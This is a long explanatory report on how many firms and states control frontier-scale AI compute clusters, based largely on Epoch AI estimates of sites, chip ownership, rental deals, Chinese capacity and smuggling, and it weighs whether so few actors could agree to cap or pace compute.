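# How many actors control frontier-scale AI clusters, and whether so few can agree to limit compute

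## Compute, clusters and agreements to limit them

Compute is the computing capacity that firms and laboratories use to develop and run artificial intelligence. The largest concentrations are clusters, which consist of thousands of specialised chips, usually in one data centre, joined by a fast network into a single system. A handful of firms, nearly all American, own or use the biggest clusters. Researchers, executives and officials have argued since at least 2023, when an open letter called for a pause in large AI experiments, over whether the parties that control these clusters could agree to limit them. Some think that so few parties could agree on a limit, while others think that a few closely matched rivals are the most driven to race.

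### Training, inference and the clusters that do both

An AI model passes through two phases. In training, a developer feeds it very large amounts of data and adjusts its internal numbers, called weights, in a single long job that can occupy much of a cluster for weeks or months. In inference, the finished model answers questions or carries out tasks. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024), the main historical statement of the case for governing compute, says that one running copy needs perhaps a few dozen chips, while training at the frontier needs tens of thousands. Even then, inference consumed most AI compute, because so many people used the models at once. Amazon's cloud division estimated inference's share at 90%.

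The same chips can usually both train AI models and run them for customers. A rule restricting chips therefore limits both uses, while a rule against very large training runs still allows a cluster to serve customers.

Sastry and colleagues calculated that a cluster of 20,000 Nvidia H100 chips, which Amazon had recently announced, would draw more than 25 megawatts, not counting networking, storage or cooling. Clusters have kept growing, so any fixed size threshold soon fails to identify the largest ones. A "frontier-scale cluster" is therefore a single site with at least half the capacity of the largest site at the same date.

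The firm that owns a cluster is often not the firm that uses it. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, notes that OpenAI and Anthropic rent the vast majority of their compute from cloud companies such as Microsoft, Oracle, Amazon and Google. The owner can cut off a tenant's access, but the tenant decides what to train. If an agreement binds only one of them, the other may be free to continue with a different partner.

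### Counting chips and counting operations

Clusters contain different kinds of chips, so analysts convert their capacity to a common unit, the H100-equivalent (H100e). Epoch AI takes the peak number of 8-bit operations a chip can perform each second, divides it by the H100's figure, and multiplies the result by the number of chips. Google's TPUv7 performs about 2.3 times as many operations as an H100, so a million of them equal about 2.3 million H100e. The unit measures only peak arithmetic speed, so two clusters with the same H100e can still differ in memory or in the speed of their connections, both of which affect how well they train a large model.

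H100e describes a stock, the capacity that someone holds at a given moment. A training run consumes operations, which engineers count in FLOP (floating-point operations, each one a sum or product of two numbers). Getting from one to the other takes four quantities:

FLOP = number of chips × peak operations per second per chip × share of the peak achieved × seconds

With 16-bit numbers, a common format for training, an H100 has a peak of about 10^15 operations per second, roughly half its 8-bit figure. If a training run on the earlier 20,000-chip cluster achieves 40% of that peak, the cluster performs 8 × 10^18 operations per second, or about 7 × 10^23 per day. It would complete about 6 × 10^25 FLOP in 90 days and reach 10^26 in about 145 days. A cluster of 100,000 such chips would reach 10^26 FLOP in 29 days.

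Executive Order 14110, which President Biden issued in October 2023 and President Trump revoked in January 2025, required developers to notify the US government of models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and owners to report any single data centre capable of more than 10^20 operations per second. A cluster with a peak speed of 10^20 operations per second, running at that speed, would perform 10^26 operations in under twelve days. A limit on chips therefore limits training only if there are also limits on how long the chips may run and what they may be used for.

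### The forms an agreement can take

A compute agreement is a commitment between firms or states to cap, report, slow or halt the use or growth of AI compute. A party is any firm or state that must consent for the agreement to work, and different kinds of agreement need different parties.

| Form | What the parties undertake | Whose consent it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Cap on training runs | To train no model above a set number of FLOP | Firms, if voluntary; one state, if it legislates for its own firms; several states, if the cap is to reach foreign developers |
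| Cap on chips or sites | To make, hold or install no more than a set capacity | States: those where manufacturers make the chips, or those that host the sites |
| Reporting | To disclose large clusters and large runs | One state for the firms under its law; several states, with help from chipmakers, for a worldwide register |
| Pacing | To develop frontier models more slowly than they could | One firm for its own models; firms and their government for a joint limit; states as well for a global one |
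| Conditional pause | To halt if named others halt, or if an agreed danger sign appears | Every party the condition names: firms, states or both |

Legislation reduces the number of parties that must agree from the number of firms to the number of states, because a state's cap binds every firm under its law, whether or not the firm would have signed an agreement. Firms acting without a government face a legal obstacle, since competition law generally forbids rivals to agree to restrict output. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026), the chief executive of Anthropic, proposed a slowdown in three steps, organized by who must take part. First, a single company can admit outside evaluators on its own. Second, companies in democratic countries can set common limits on the rate of progress, though some forms of coordination would need government support. Third, democratic and authoritarian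 governments would have to deal with each other.

*AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (Huamani and Chan, 2026) reports that he ranked the possible agreements for that last step by difficulty. A ban on narrow and plainly dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons, would be the easiest. Joint testing of models before release would be harder, and a "speed limit" on AI systems that build their own successors would be harder still. Full pacing or a pause would be the hardest. Sam Altman of OpenAI replied that companies need not wait for an antitrust exemption before working on safety. Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian developer Cohere, objected to the exemption itself on grounds of legitimacy, because a few powerful laboratories in one country would be setting the limits for everyone else, even if the deal worked.

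People use "pacing" to mean different things. Broadly, it means any deliberate slowing of frontier development, including a temporary halt. Amodei (2026) used it more narrowly, to mean allowing enough time to make models safe and have outsiders confirm that they are, and in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* called stopping or pausing "both infeasible and undesirable". Pacing need not limit the stock of compute. A developer could hold back its next model while its clusters kept growing, and would then be able to speed up again very quickly.

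A cap on chip production would act much earlier in the supply chain. Sastry and colleagues considered an annual quota on the number of AI chips that manufacturers may produce, which would slow every developer without needing their agreement. The drawbacks they listed were higher prices, which would most hurt those who already struggle to afford compute; opposition from powerful chipmakers; and less investment in factories that take years to build. As an alternative, they described a reserve, in which one or more governments would buy most of the advanced chips at market prices and release them at a chosen rate.

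### Why researchers thought compute governable

In 2024, Sastry and colleagues argued that compute has four advantages over the other inputs to AI, which are data, algorithms and skilled people. It is detectable, because a large cluster fills an industrial building, draws as much power as tens of thousands of homes and needs permits. It is excludable, because whoever holds a chip can stop others from using it, whereas anyone can copy a published algorithm at almost no cost. The US government tried to restrict the RSA encryption algorithm in the 1970s and failed. Compute is also quantifiable, because inspectors can count chips and look up what each can do. Finally, the supply chain for chips is very concentrated.

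These properties matter most at the training stage, when a developer still needs a cluster that is large, expensive and hard to hide. Once a model exists, thieves can steal it or its owner can give it away, and each copy runs on hardware too small to notice.

The paper's nineteen authors disagreed about which policies were desirable, and they recorded several weaknesses in the general case for governing compute. Owners might put data centres underground or inside other industrial plants. Finding a data centre does not reveal what its chips are computing. Training compute is only a rough proxy for what a model can do, and better algorithms reduce the compute needed for any given ability. They also quoted Henry Kissinger and Graham Allison, who disagreed with the general case, arguing that arms control worked for nuclear weapons because they are physical and countable, while the essence of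 AI is "conceptual". Sastry and colleagues could reply that the concepts still have to run on chips. How far that reply holds depends on whether anyone can build the checks. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) argues that policymakers still invoke the same properties of compute, but that their instruments assume technical feasibility without demonstrating it.

Concentrated chip supply also differs from concentrated ownership of clusters. In the figures Sastry and colleagues gathered, the Taiwanese company TSMC made the large majority of the most advanced AI chips, using lithography machines that only the Dutch firm ASML makes. Nvidia had over 90% of the market for designing data-centre graphics processors. Three companies dominated cloud rental outside China, and there were tens of frontier developers. The number of parties therefore ranged from one to several dozen, depending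 on the layer of the industry.

Concentrated manufacturing and concentrated ownership help limit compute in different ways. A manufacturing bottleneck lets the few states that control it restrict buyers without their consent, as US export controls on chips for China have done since October 2022. Concentrated ownership leaves negotiators with fewer firms to deal with and inspectors with fewer sites to check. Either can exist without the other. A sole chipmaker may sell to hundreds of owners, and a country that makes its own chips may have only two or three large owners. *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes cloud companies as intermediaries that could keep records, verify compliance and enforce limits, since they can see how much compute a tenant uses and cut it off.

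### Two claims about small numbers

People who expect a small group to agree point out that each additional party adds interests to satisfy and sites to inspect. If a few firms or states hold most frontier capacity, each can watch the others closely, a large breach stands out, and few outsiders are ready to replace the compute that the signatories give up. Each also has a strong interest in avoiding a disaster that it could help cause. Sastry and colleagues noted that the spread of compute to many states could make coordination harder. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) likewise observed that centralised compute reduces the number of governments whose participation is crucial. A small group can also move fast. Berkowitz (2026) reported in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that the four biggest AI laboratories endorsed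 a slower pace within nine hours on one Saturday in September 2026.

The opposing claim is that firms that are nearly level always have an incentive to race, which means spending more, moving faster or taking less care because a rival may get ahead. When the gaps are small, a short delay or sprint can change who leads. Having only a few firms makes this worse, because one that defects, openly or in secret, has only a handful of competitors to overtake and may pass them all at once. Amodei described such a race when he called a six-week delay at Anthropic very substantial and said that American frontier companies are "rarely more than a few months apart" (quoted in Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) describes the industry as a handful of companies in "an outright race" for market share and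 investors' money. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement signed by 1,171 employees of frontier companies, says that each company and each country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone.

A person can believe both. The same employees asked the US government to support an international effort to build tools for slowing down together, which would make little sense if they thought rivalry made agreement impossible. Having few actors may make a bargain easier to reach, while near-equality between them raises the gain from breaking it. The dispute is then over which effect is larger, and when.

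The first claim would gain support if a small group accepted a limit that required a real sacrifice, such as postponing a model or not building a site, and kept to it while a rival could gain by cheating. It would also gain support if such agreements weakened as new parties arrived. The second would gain support if firms cut testing or raised spending when a competitor caught up, dropped a planned delay after a rival's release, or took more care when they were far ahead. Public endorsements of restraint are weak evidence for either claim, since a firm that means to race loses little by making one.

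### What would make an agreement tractable

An agreement is tractable if it is reachable, checkable and durable. It is reachable if the parties whose consent it needs would accept it in circumstances that could plausibly arise while the limit still mattered. It is checkable if each party can detect a serious breach early enough to respond. It is durable if it survives when defection becomes profitable, when new cluster owners appear, and when the technology changes.

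The number of parties matters most for reaching an agreement, but checking compliance depends at least as much on where the chips are and how developers use them. Scher and Thiergart warn that developers could spread one large training run over many sites of perhaps 5,000 chips each, so inspectors might have to monitor quite small data centres even under a treaty with only two signatories. Better algorithms would weaken a fixed compute cap over time. If a group of leading developers agreed never to exceed 10^26 FLOP, they could still train a more capable model each year, and firms with much smaller clusters that had not signed could build models as capable as those the leaders could build at the time of signing.

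## Which firms own and use the largest clusters

Analysts can count the firms behind frontier compute by site, by ownership or by use. Each count gives about five firms, but the firms differ between counts. Eight appear in at least one: Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Oracle, OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI), the AI business of Elon Musk's SpaceX. Few of these firms disclose how much compute they hold, so the best available figures are Epoch AI's estimates. The errors in these estimates are large enough to move a firm into or out of a count.

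### How Epoch AI estimates the size of a site

Epoch AI's *Methodology* for its data-centre database starts with news reports, company announcements and satellite images. The images distinguish an AI data centre from a warehouse by showing rows of cooling units outside or on the roof, a line of backup generators and an electrical substation. Epoch then looks for documents such as the air-quality permit applications that American companies normally have to file for diesel generators. These give the number and capacity of the generators and sometimes include blueprints. Investor filings and executives' remarks add details, and drone video can show whether the equipment is running.

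If nobody has disclosed which chips a site holds, the researchers start from its cooling equipment, because the heat that a building must shed depends on the power its computers draw. Epoch AI calls the capacity of the computing hardware alone "IT power":

IT power = capacity of one cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

The overhead allows for heat from lighting and power supplies. The number of chips is the IT power divided by the power that one chip needs, including its share of the server and other hardware. The type of chip is often inferred too, from what the owner was buying about three months earlier.

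Oracle owns the chips at the Abilene, Texas, cluster, and OpenAI uses them. Outsiders can check the cluster's size against its reported power. According to Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene*, the builder, Crusoe, reported 103 megawatts of IT power per building, and the first building holds about 50,000 of Nvidia's GB200 chips. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) lists each chip at about 2,090 watts and 2.53 times the peak speed of an H100. Fifty thousand chips would therefore draw about 104 megawatts, close to Crusoe's figure, and equal about 127,000 H100e. Eight such buildings would hold slightly more than a million H100e.

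Most sites offer fewer ways to check an estimate. Epoch AI estimates that its figure for a site's IT power is within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80% of the time. It once mistook air-cooled condensers at a Microsoft site in Wisconsin for cooling towers and calculated 1.5 gigawatts, which was impossible for a building of that size. Standard Amazon buildings have no visible cooling equipment, so the model does not work on them. On 3 December 2026 the database covered an estimated 46% of the world's working AI compute, with a 90% range of 30% to 79%. Much of the rest is probably in small data centres, which are harder to find than the giant ones that matter for a count of frontier-scale clusters.

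### The count by site

Epoch AI ranked Meta's Prometheus site in Ohio as the largest cluster on 28 May in a June 2026 table, with about 760,000 H100 equivalents (H100e). The threshold for a frontier-scale cluster, half the size of the largest, was therefore about 380,000 H100e. Five companies owned a site above it: Meta, Amazon (690,000 in New Carlisle, Indiana), SpaceXAI (560,000 at Colossus 2 in Memphis), Oracle (510,000 at Abilene) and Microsoft (450,000 in Wisconsin). Google owned more AI chips than any other company but had no site above the threshold because it spreads its chips over many campuses.

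Epoch AI has since cut its May figure for Prometheus to 419,000 H100e. Meta put many of the chips there in weatherproof tents, and Epoch AI's *Meta Prometheus* now treats those tents as still unfinished in May. On the new figures, New Carlisle held the record at the end of May, with 686,000 H100e, and Meta has never held it. The line drops to 343,000, and the same five owners still pass it.

Epoch AI published two rankings, one in November 2026 and one around the start of December. Each also lists five owners, but the lists differ by one name.

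| Site | Chip owner | Users | November: H100e (share of record) | Early December: H100e (share of record) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2, Tennessee | SpaceXAI | SpaceXAI, Anthropic, Cursor | 1,112,000 (100%) | 1,475,000 (100%) |
| Abilene, Texas | Oracle | OpenAI | 1,019,000 (92%) | 1,019,000 (69%) |
| New Carlisle, Indiana | Amazon | Anthropic | 818,000 (74%) | 818,000 (55%) |
| Prometheus, Ohio | Meta | Meta | 536,000 (48%) | 770,000 (52%) |
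| Fairwater Atlanta, Georgia | Microsoft | OpenAI and Microsoft (likely) | 769,000 (69%) | 769,000 (52%) |
| Pryor (North), Oklahoma | Google | Google DeepMind (speculative) | 637,000 (57%) | 637,000 (43%) |

In November, Google met the threshold and Meta did not. Epoch AI then raised its size estimates for xAI's Colossus 2 by a third and Meta's Prometheus by more than two fifths, which put Meta above the threshold and Google below it.

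Some of these figures are based on observation and others on construction schedules. At Prometheus, infrared drone video from 31 August showed heat from four tents, which supports the figure of 536,000. The step to 770,000 relies mainly on documents projecting that two gas power plants would be ready by late 2026. At Abilene, an Oracle executive told investors on 10 September that the company had delivered six of the eight buildings, or about 764,000 H100e. Oracle gave no date for the last two, so Epoch AI estimated 1 November from the approximate time the earlier buildings had taken. Epoch AI's *Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle* bases the increase from 686,000 to 818,000 on a rule of thumb about how soon a building starts operating after it has a roof. Google's figure has firmer evidence of operation, because Epoch AI's *Google Pryor (North)* cites drone images from September of cooling fans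 turning.

The count depends on which of these steps one accepts. If Colossus 2 is counted at 1,475,000 and the autumn's inferred additions elsewhere are left out, only SpaceXAI, Oracle and Microsoft pass the line. If those additions are included and Colossus 2 stays at its earlier 1,112,000, all six owners pass. An error of a factor of 1.4 in the Colossus 2 figure could change the count even more, by lowering the line to 527,000, which all six pass, or raising it to 1,033,000, which only SpaceXAI passes. The error is probably smaller, because Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* used SpaceX's stock-market listing filing, which describes the site's chips and power, for the June figure. Even so, Prometheus and Fairwater Atlanta clear the December line by only about 4%. It is therefore safer to say that six companies have a site at or near frontier scale than to give an exact list of five.

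There may be a seventh owner. DayOne's Nusajaya campus in Malaysia, the largest site outside the United States by power, had 473 megawatts in November, and Epoch AI's June table listed no owner for the chips there. However, the site is probably below the threshold.

Forecasts suggest the list will shorten, at least for a while. In August Epoch AI expected Colossus 2 to reach 1,824,000 H100e in February 2027, which would raise the line to 912,000. Of the sites that pass now, only Colossus 2 and Abilene would still pass, until Prometheus rejoined them in April with a forecast 916,000. Fairwater Atlanta has no further growth planned, and New Carlisle's next expansion is due in 2028. A new site could change the list again. Epoch AI's *Microsoft Fairwater Wisconsin* projects 4,528,000 H100e at that site by mid-2028, three times the current record. The accuracy of such forecasts has been mixed.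 The June table projected that Colossus 2 would pass 1.1 million at the start of July, and Epoch AI now dates that step to mid-June. The table also projected 510,000 H100e at an Amazon site in Mississippi by September 2026, but Epoch AI's *Amazon Madison Mega Site* now gives 2028 for that step.

Owners must keep building to stay on the list. The record for a single site has doubled about every seven months since August 2024, so a site that ties the record and then stops growing will be half the size of the new record about seven months later.

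Counting single sites also leaves out networks of sites. Epoch AI treats buildings within roughly ten kilometres of one another as one site, whether or not a network joins them, and treats more distant buildings as separate even if they work together. Microsoft's *From Wisconsin to Atlanta* describes several sites supporting one training job. Microsoft's two Fairwater sites together hold about 1.2 million H100e, which would rank the pair second in the world. Albergotti (2025) reported in *AWS’ mega multistate AI data center is powering Anthropic’s Claude* that the Amazon cluster for Anthropic spans Pennsylvania, Indiana and Mississippi, and that most of its chips run inference. Google's Pryor site and its campuses in New Albany (324,000 H100e) and Mesa (290,000) together hold about 1.25 million H100e. A rule covering only very large single sites could therefore miss the company with the most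 chips.

### The count by ownership

Total chip ownership gives a steadier count. The five hyperscalers (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) held 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. Google had the equivalent of about 5 million H100s, roughly a quarter of the world total. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) attributes almost 4 million of these to TPUs, the chips Google designs itself, with a range of 3.1 to 4.5 million. Chinese companies together held slightly more than 5% of the world total, not counting smuggled chips or capacity rented abroad.

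SpaceXAI has the largest site but a small share of total AI compute. Its two Memphis data centres held about 550,000 H100e at the end of 2025, less than 3% of the roughly 20 million that chipmakers had sold. SpaceXAI and the hyperscalers are the six firms that own sites at or near frontier scale, and together they held almost three quarters of the world's AI compute.

Epoch AI's *Methodology* for chip ownership bases these estimates mainly on Nvidia's repeated statement to investors that its biggest cloud customers bring in about half of its data-centre revenue. Epoch AI divides that revenue among the customers using financial analysts' estimates, then compares the result with each company's reported capital spending. For 2025, this gave Microsoft about 21% of Nvidia's data-centre sales, Meta 13%, and Amazon and Google 9% each. These percentages exclude Google's and Amazon's own chips. The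 method is weakest for Oracle, which few analysts covered until recently. Dividing Nvidia's sales wrongly among the five companies would change their order but would barely affect their combined share.

The company that owns a cluster's chips may not own the building. The data-centre company QTS built Fairwater Atlanta and leases it to Microsoft, and Crusoe built Abilene for Oracle's chips. The number of chip owners may also grow. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* reports that SoftBank, the Japanese investment company, is to own the hardware at two of the American sites planned for OpenAI, and that Oracle is to own it at the others.

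### The count by use

Both counts of owners omit OpenAI and Anthropic, which rent their clusters. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much compute five frontier developers used for research, training and inference in December 2025. The figures for two of them, Google DeepMind and Meta Superintelligence Labs, exclude compute that their parent companies use for other purposes or rent out.

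| Developer | Median, H100e | 90% range, H100e | Share of the five |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 | 28% |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 | 26% |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 | 19% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 | 16% |
| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 | 10% |

The ranges are wider where the evidence is weaker. OpenAI disclosed its power capacity, 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025, and Epoch AI estimated the number of chips from that figure and the mix of chips Nvidia was selling. A separate calculation from OpenAI's reported $16.3 billion in cloud spending gave 1.64 million H100e, close to the figure in the table. The main source for Anthropic is a leaked OpenAI memo to investors, which put Anthropic's capacity at 1.4 gigawatts. Anthropic's cloud bill that year was only about 42% of OpenAI's,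 which suggests a wider gap than the memo does, though cheaper chips or a late surge in capacity could account for the difference. The ranges for Google and Meta are the widest because neither company discloses how it divides its chips between frontier models and uses such as advertising.

Economists summarise how evenly a few firms divide a market by squaring each firm's share and adding the squares, a measure known as the Herfindahl-Hirschman index. Here the medians give

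0.284² + 0.258² + 0.194² + 0.163² + 0.100² ≈ 0.22

The reciprocal, 1 ÷ 0.22, is about 4.5, so the five are as concentrated as 4.5 users of equal size would be. Five exactly equal users would score 0.20. Within Epoch AI's ranges, the equivalent number could be as low as about 3.6, if the true values were as unequal as possible, or as high as about 4.9, if they were as equal as possible. The index covers only these five developers and treats them as the whole market, so it doesn't measure how concentrated AI compute is in general. It does show that no developer was far ahead of all the others. OpenAI's median was only 10% above Google DeepMind's, and their ranges overlap almost completely. The racing argument assumes this kind of near-equality.

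### Rental deals between rivals

Many of the firms that the three counts treat as separate are each other's customers. In 2025 Anthropic rented mainly from Amazon and Google. In 2026 it added CoreWeave, a cloud company that specialises in AI chips, and then SpaceXAI, a direct competitor. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) reports that Anthropic agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, SpaceXAI's older Memphis site, and part of Colossus 2, for up to $15 billion a year. OpenAI rents mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, and has also signed with Google and Amazon. Meta began renting from Google, Oracle and CoreWeave in late 2025, even though it owned more compute than OpenAI rented.

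| Chip owner | Frontier developers and other AI firms among its tenants | Its own frontier developer |
|---|---|---|
| Google | Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta | Google DeepMind |
| Amazon | Anthropic, OpenAI | None among the five |
| Microsoft | OpenAI | None among the five |
| Oracle | OpenAI, Meta | None |
| CoreWeave | OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta | None |
| SpaceXAI | Anthropic, Google, Cursor | SpaceXAI |

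Google rents chips to three of the other four developers and, according to Epoch AI, also rents some from SpaceX. Meta may also start leasing out computing capacity. Data Centre Magazine's *Top 10* (2026) says that in July 2026 Meta was reportedly in talks to lease Anthropic up to $10 billion of capacity over two years.

A rental deal can change developers' shares of compute much faster than construction can. Colossus 1 holds about 300,000 H100e, roughly half of what SpaceXAI used in December 2025 and a quarter of what Anthropic used. Moving that amount from SpaceXAI to Anthropic, with everything else unchanged, would put Anthropic close behind Google DeepMind and reduce the equivalent number of equal users from 4.5 to 4.2. The December figures are therefore already out of date as a measure of what each developer could train. An agreement that assigned each developer a quota would have to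 settle whether rented chips count against the owner's quota or the renter's, since otherwise both might leave them out.

It is sometimes unclear which firm counts as the user of a cluster. Microsoft runs OpenAI's models for its own customers on chips that OpenAI probably does not control, and since April 2026 OpenAI has received no share of that revenue. Epoch AI excludes this compute from OpenAI's total, which might be up to 25% higher if it were included. Epoch does include the comparable compute for Anthropic's models, perhaps 10% of Anthropic's total, because Anthropic pays for it.

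A company that rents out its cluster can be a party to an agreement or a means of enforcing one, depending on what the agreement limits and who imposes it. If the agreement limits installed chips, the owner is a party because it installs them. If it limits training runs, the customer decides whether to run them, and the owner's role is to measure the customer's use and cut it off after a breach. A government could require owners to do this by law, whether or not they consent. Under a voluntary agreement, owners would have to agree to police their own customers, so they would also be parties.

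Some landlords would be more credible in that role than others. Oracle and CoreWeave have no frontier developer of their own to favour, but they lose income if a tenant cuts back. Google and SpaceXAI compete with the tenants they would police. Anthropic would have reason to fear that either might exaggerate a breach or learn too much about its training runs, while outsiders might fear that a landlord earning billions of dollars a year from one customer would overlook a breach. No landlord sees all of a large tenant's activity. Amazon can measure what Anthropic does on Amazon's chips, but not what Anthropic does in Memphis. A cap on a developer's total compute would therefore require several competing landlords to pool their records, probably through an independent inspector.

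### Compute outside the leading developers

The five developers probably used less than half of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025, as Epoch AI estimated in May 2026. Their December medians add up to 6.1 million H100e. That is 31% of the roughly 20 million that chipmakers had sold, but some of those chips were not yet running. If chips take three months to enter service, about 16 million were working and the five used 38% of them. If they take six months, about 12 million were working and the share was 51%, just over half. Smaller language-model developers, companies running freely available models, and systems that recommend posts or generate images and video probably account for much of the rest.

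OpenAI and Anthropic together went from using about 0.6 million H100e to 2.9 million during 2025, while the world's stock roughly tripled. Their share, measured against chips sold, rose from about 9% to about 15%. Estimates of use stop at December 2025, so a further rise in 2026 is plausible but still a forecast. In May, Epoch AI expected the two firms' compute to roughly quadruple again during 2026, while the world's grew about threefold. If their share started at 20% and grew by a third each year, it would reach about 40% after two and a half years and about 80% after five. Epoch AI doubts that this pace can last so long, because once the two firms use most of the chips, they can grow only as fast as factories produce them.

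An agreement among only the five developers would currently leave about half or more of the world's AI compute uncovered, and a newcomer or a firm that had refused to sign could try to rent some of it. Much of that compute belongs to the hyperscalers, which own 71% of all AI compute and also supply the leading developers. An agreement that included the owners would therefore cover far more compute and need only a few more signatories.

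## Which states host or control the largest clusters

A state can have power over a cluster in three ways. If the cluster is on its territory, the state can inspect the building, cut off the electricity or seize the chips. If its law binds the company that owns the chips, it can order that company to report, shut down or refuse a customer, even at a site abroad. If it controls something needed to make the chips, such as a factory or a crucial machine, it can prevent new clusters and expansions, but it cannot switch off chips already running.

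The United States leads by a wide margin on the first two. Every known frontier-scale cluster is there, and the six companies with a site at or near that size are all American. The Carnegie Endowment (2026), a Washington think tank, estimated that the United States had almost three quarters of the world's advanced AI clusters in May 2025. It expected the biggest American technology companies to spend about $670 billion on clusters in 2026. Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* reports that Alibaba, one of China's largest AI companies, plans to invest $53 billion over three years, while Microsoft spent about $80 billion in 2025.

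### China's sites and their owners

Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, or a little more than 1 million H100e. According to Epoch AI, their share had been falling, and each of the top American hyperscalers owned more than all Chinese companies combined. All the Chinese-owned chips together would have made a cluster about as large as the Abilene cluster is now.

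The largest Chinese site in Epoch AI's directory is a campus in Inner Mongolia owned by the data-centre company VNET. Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* estimates that it holds 123,000 H100e of Huawei's Ascend chips, about 8% of Colossus 2's total and a sixth of the December threshold for a frontier-scale cluster. ByteDance, the company behind TikTok, may own and use the chips. Epoch AI projects that the campus will hold 388,000 H100e in the third quarter of 2027, but the threshold will probably have passed 900,000 by then.

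The best-documented Chinese site is Huawei's Horinger campus, also in Inner Mongolia. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, counted the cooling units on its roofs in satellite images. Four buildings had enough cooling for AI chips, and three of them seemed to be running. They estimated that these three held about 105,000 Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 of the older 910B, based on Huawei's chip sales four months before each building opened. Each 910C performs about 0.76 times as many operations as an H100, which put the total at 81,000 H100e, with a 90% range of 36,000 to 141,000. The central estimate was 7% of Colossus 2 in November, and even the top of the range is less than 10% of Epoch AI's higher December estimate for Colossus 2. Cottier and Bye searched Chinese data-centre hubs broadly and thought only the VNET campus and another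 Huawei site, at Wuhu, were likely to match or exceed Horinger.

Epoch AI's *Alibaba Zhangbei*, updated in July, puts Alibaba's site in Zhangbei, near Beijing, at 32,000 H100e. It estimates that the site uses the H20, a slower chip that Nvidia designed for export to China. Epoch AI's June table had put the site at 130,000 H100e in early 2026.

Chinese sites also get less computing from each megawatt. Zhangbei gets about 190 H100e per megawatt of IT power, Horinger about 480 and the VNET campus about 560, compared with about 1,230 for the first building at Abilene. A limit on megawatts, which inspectors can estimate from satellite images, would therefore allow an American owner roughly two to six times as much compute as a Chinese one.

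Alibaba, ByteDance, Huawei and Tencent are among China's main AI developers, and they also run cloud data centres. Smaller developers rent from companies like these. Epoch AI's *What we learned from 1604 Chinese AI job postings* found that Moonshot was hiring someone to procure cloud compute, while MiniMax and DeepSeek were recruiting for data centres of their own. An agreement among firms would need several Chinese companies to sign, though the Chinese government could bind all of them with a single order.

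### Smuggled chips and chips rented abroad

The 5% figure omits smuggled chips and capacity that Chinese companies rent abroad. Each may be as large as the holdings it counts.

The highest estimate of smuggling comes from SemiAnalysis, a chip industry research firm. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) says that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips have ended up in China. Assuming that figure is the power of the computing hardware, the chips would amount to about 1.2 million H100e if they were all H100s, or about 1.8 million if they were all newer GB200s.

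Their public evidence comes from trade statistics. Taiwan records where it ships goods, while China records where goods were made, even if they arrive through a third country. China reports importing 75 times as much server value from Taiwan as Taiwan reports exporting to China. Some of these are ordinary servers, which share a customs code with AI servers, but those linked to Malaysia and Indonesia cost $350,000 to $450,000 each on average, which suggests they are AI hardware. Nanos and his co-authors put this trade at $11 billion or more in 2026. If a server with eight of Nvidia's Blackwell chips costs $400,000, that would buy about 27,500 servers, or 550,000 H100e. The public figures for 2026 therefore support less than half of the estimate, and the rest depends on earlier shipments, other routes and the firm's private data.

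Epoch AI was more sceptical in April 2026. It cited an estimate that smugglers moved over 100,000 Nvidia chips to China in 2024 but doubted that smuggling had reached the millions of chips needed to narrow the gap much. Both could be right if smuggling surged in 2026, when the average price of the servers in the trade data rose sharply. There is also some direct evidence, though of very few chips. Liu's *Nvidia’s Powerful B300 Chips Spotted on Chinese State-Owned Network* reports that an Israeli security firm found 32 banned chips on systems linked to China Telecom's network.

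Chinese companies also rent Nvidia chips in other countries. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026), citing the *South China Morning Post*, put this remote capacity at about 1 million H100e in 2026 and forecast 2.8 million by the end of 2027. A new American rule took effect a few weeks after the forecast. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that data centres now need a licence to use advanced American chips if they provide significant compute to companies headquartered in China. The US government can therefore cut off rented capacity by regulation, which it cannot do with chips that have already been smuggled.

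These omissions probably explain some of the disagreement over the size of the American lead. The five hyperscalers alone owned about 14 times as much compute as Chinese companies at the end of 2025. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, puts the national ratio at about 9 to 1. Dan Wang, in Freedom Frequency's *America and China* (November 2026), puts it at about 7 to 1, and AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* uses 5 to 1. *Why America Wins* also notes that Chinese companies spent about a quarter as much as American ones on AI chips in 2025, and tentatively estimates that sanctions make compute 60% more expensive for them. Together, these figures would mean that American companies bought about 6.4 times as much compute that year.

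### The Gulf, Southeast Asia and Europe

Epoch AI lists a few large sites outside both countries in its June table.

| Site | Chip owner | User | H100e in spring 2026 | Projected H100e |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nusajaya, Malaysia | Not listed | Not listed | 280,000 | 490,000 (October 2026) |
| Batam, Indonesia | Oracle (American) | Not listed | 84,000 | None listed |
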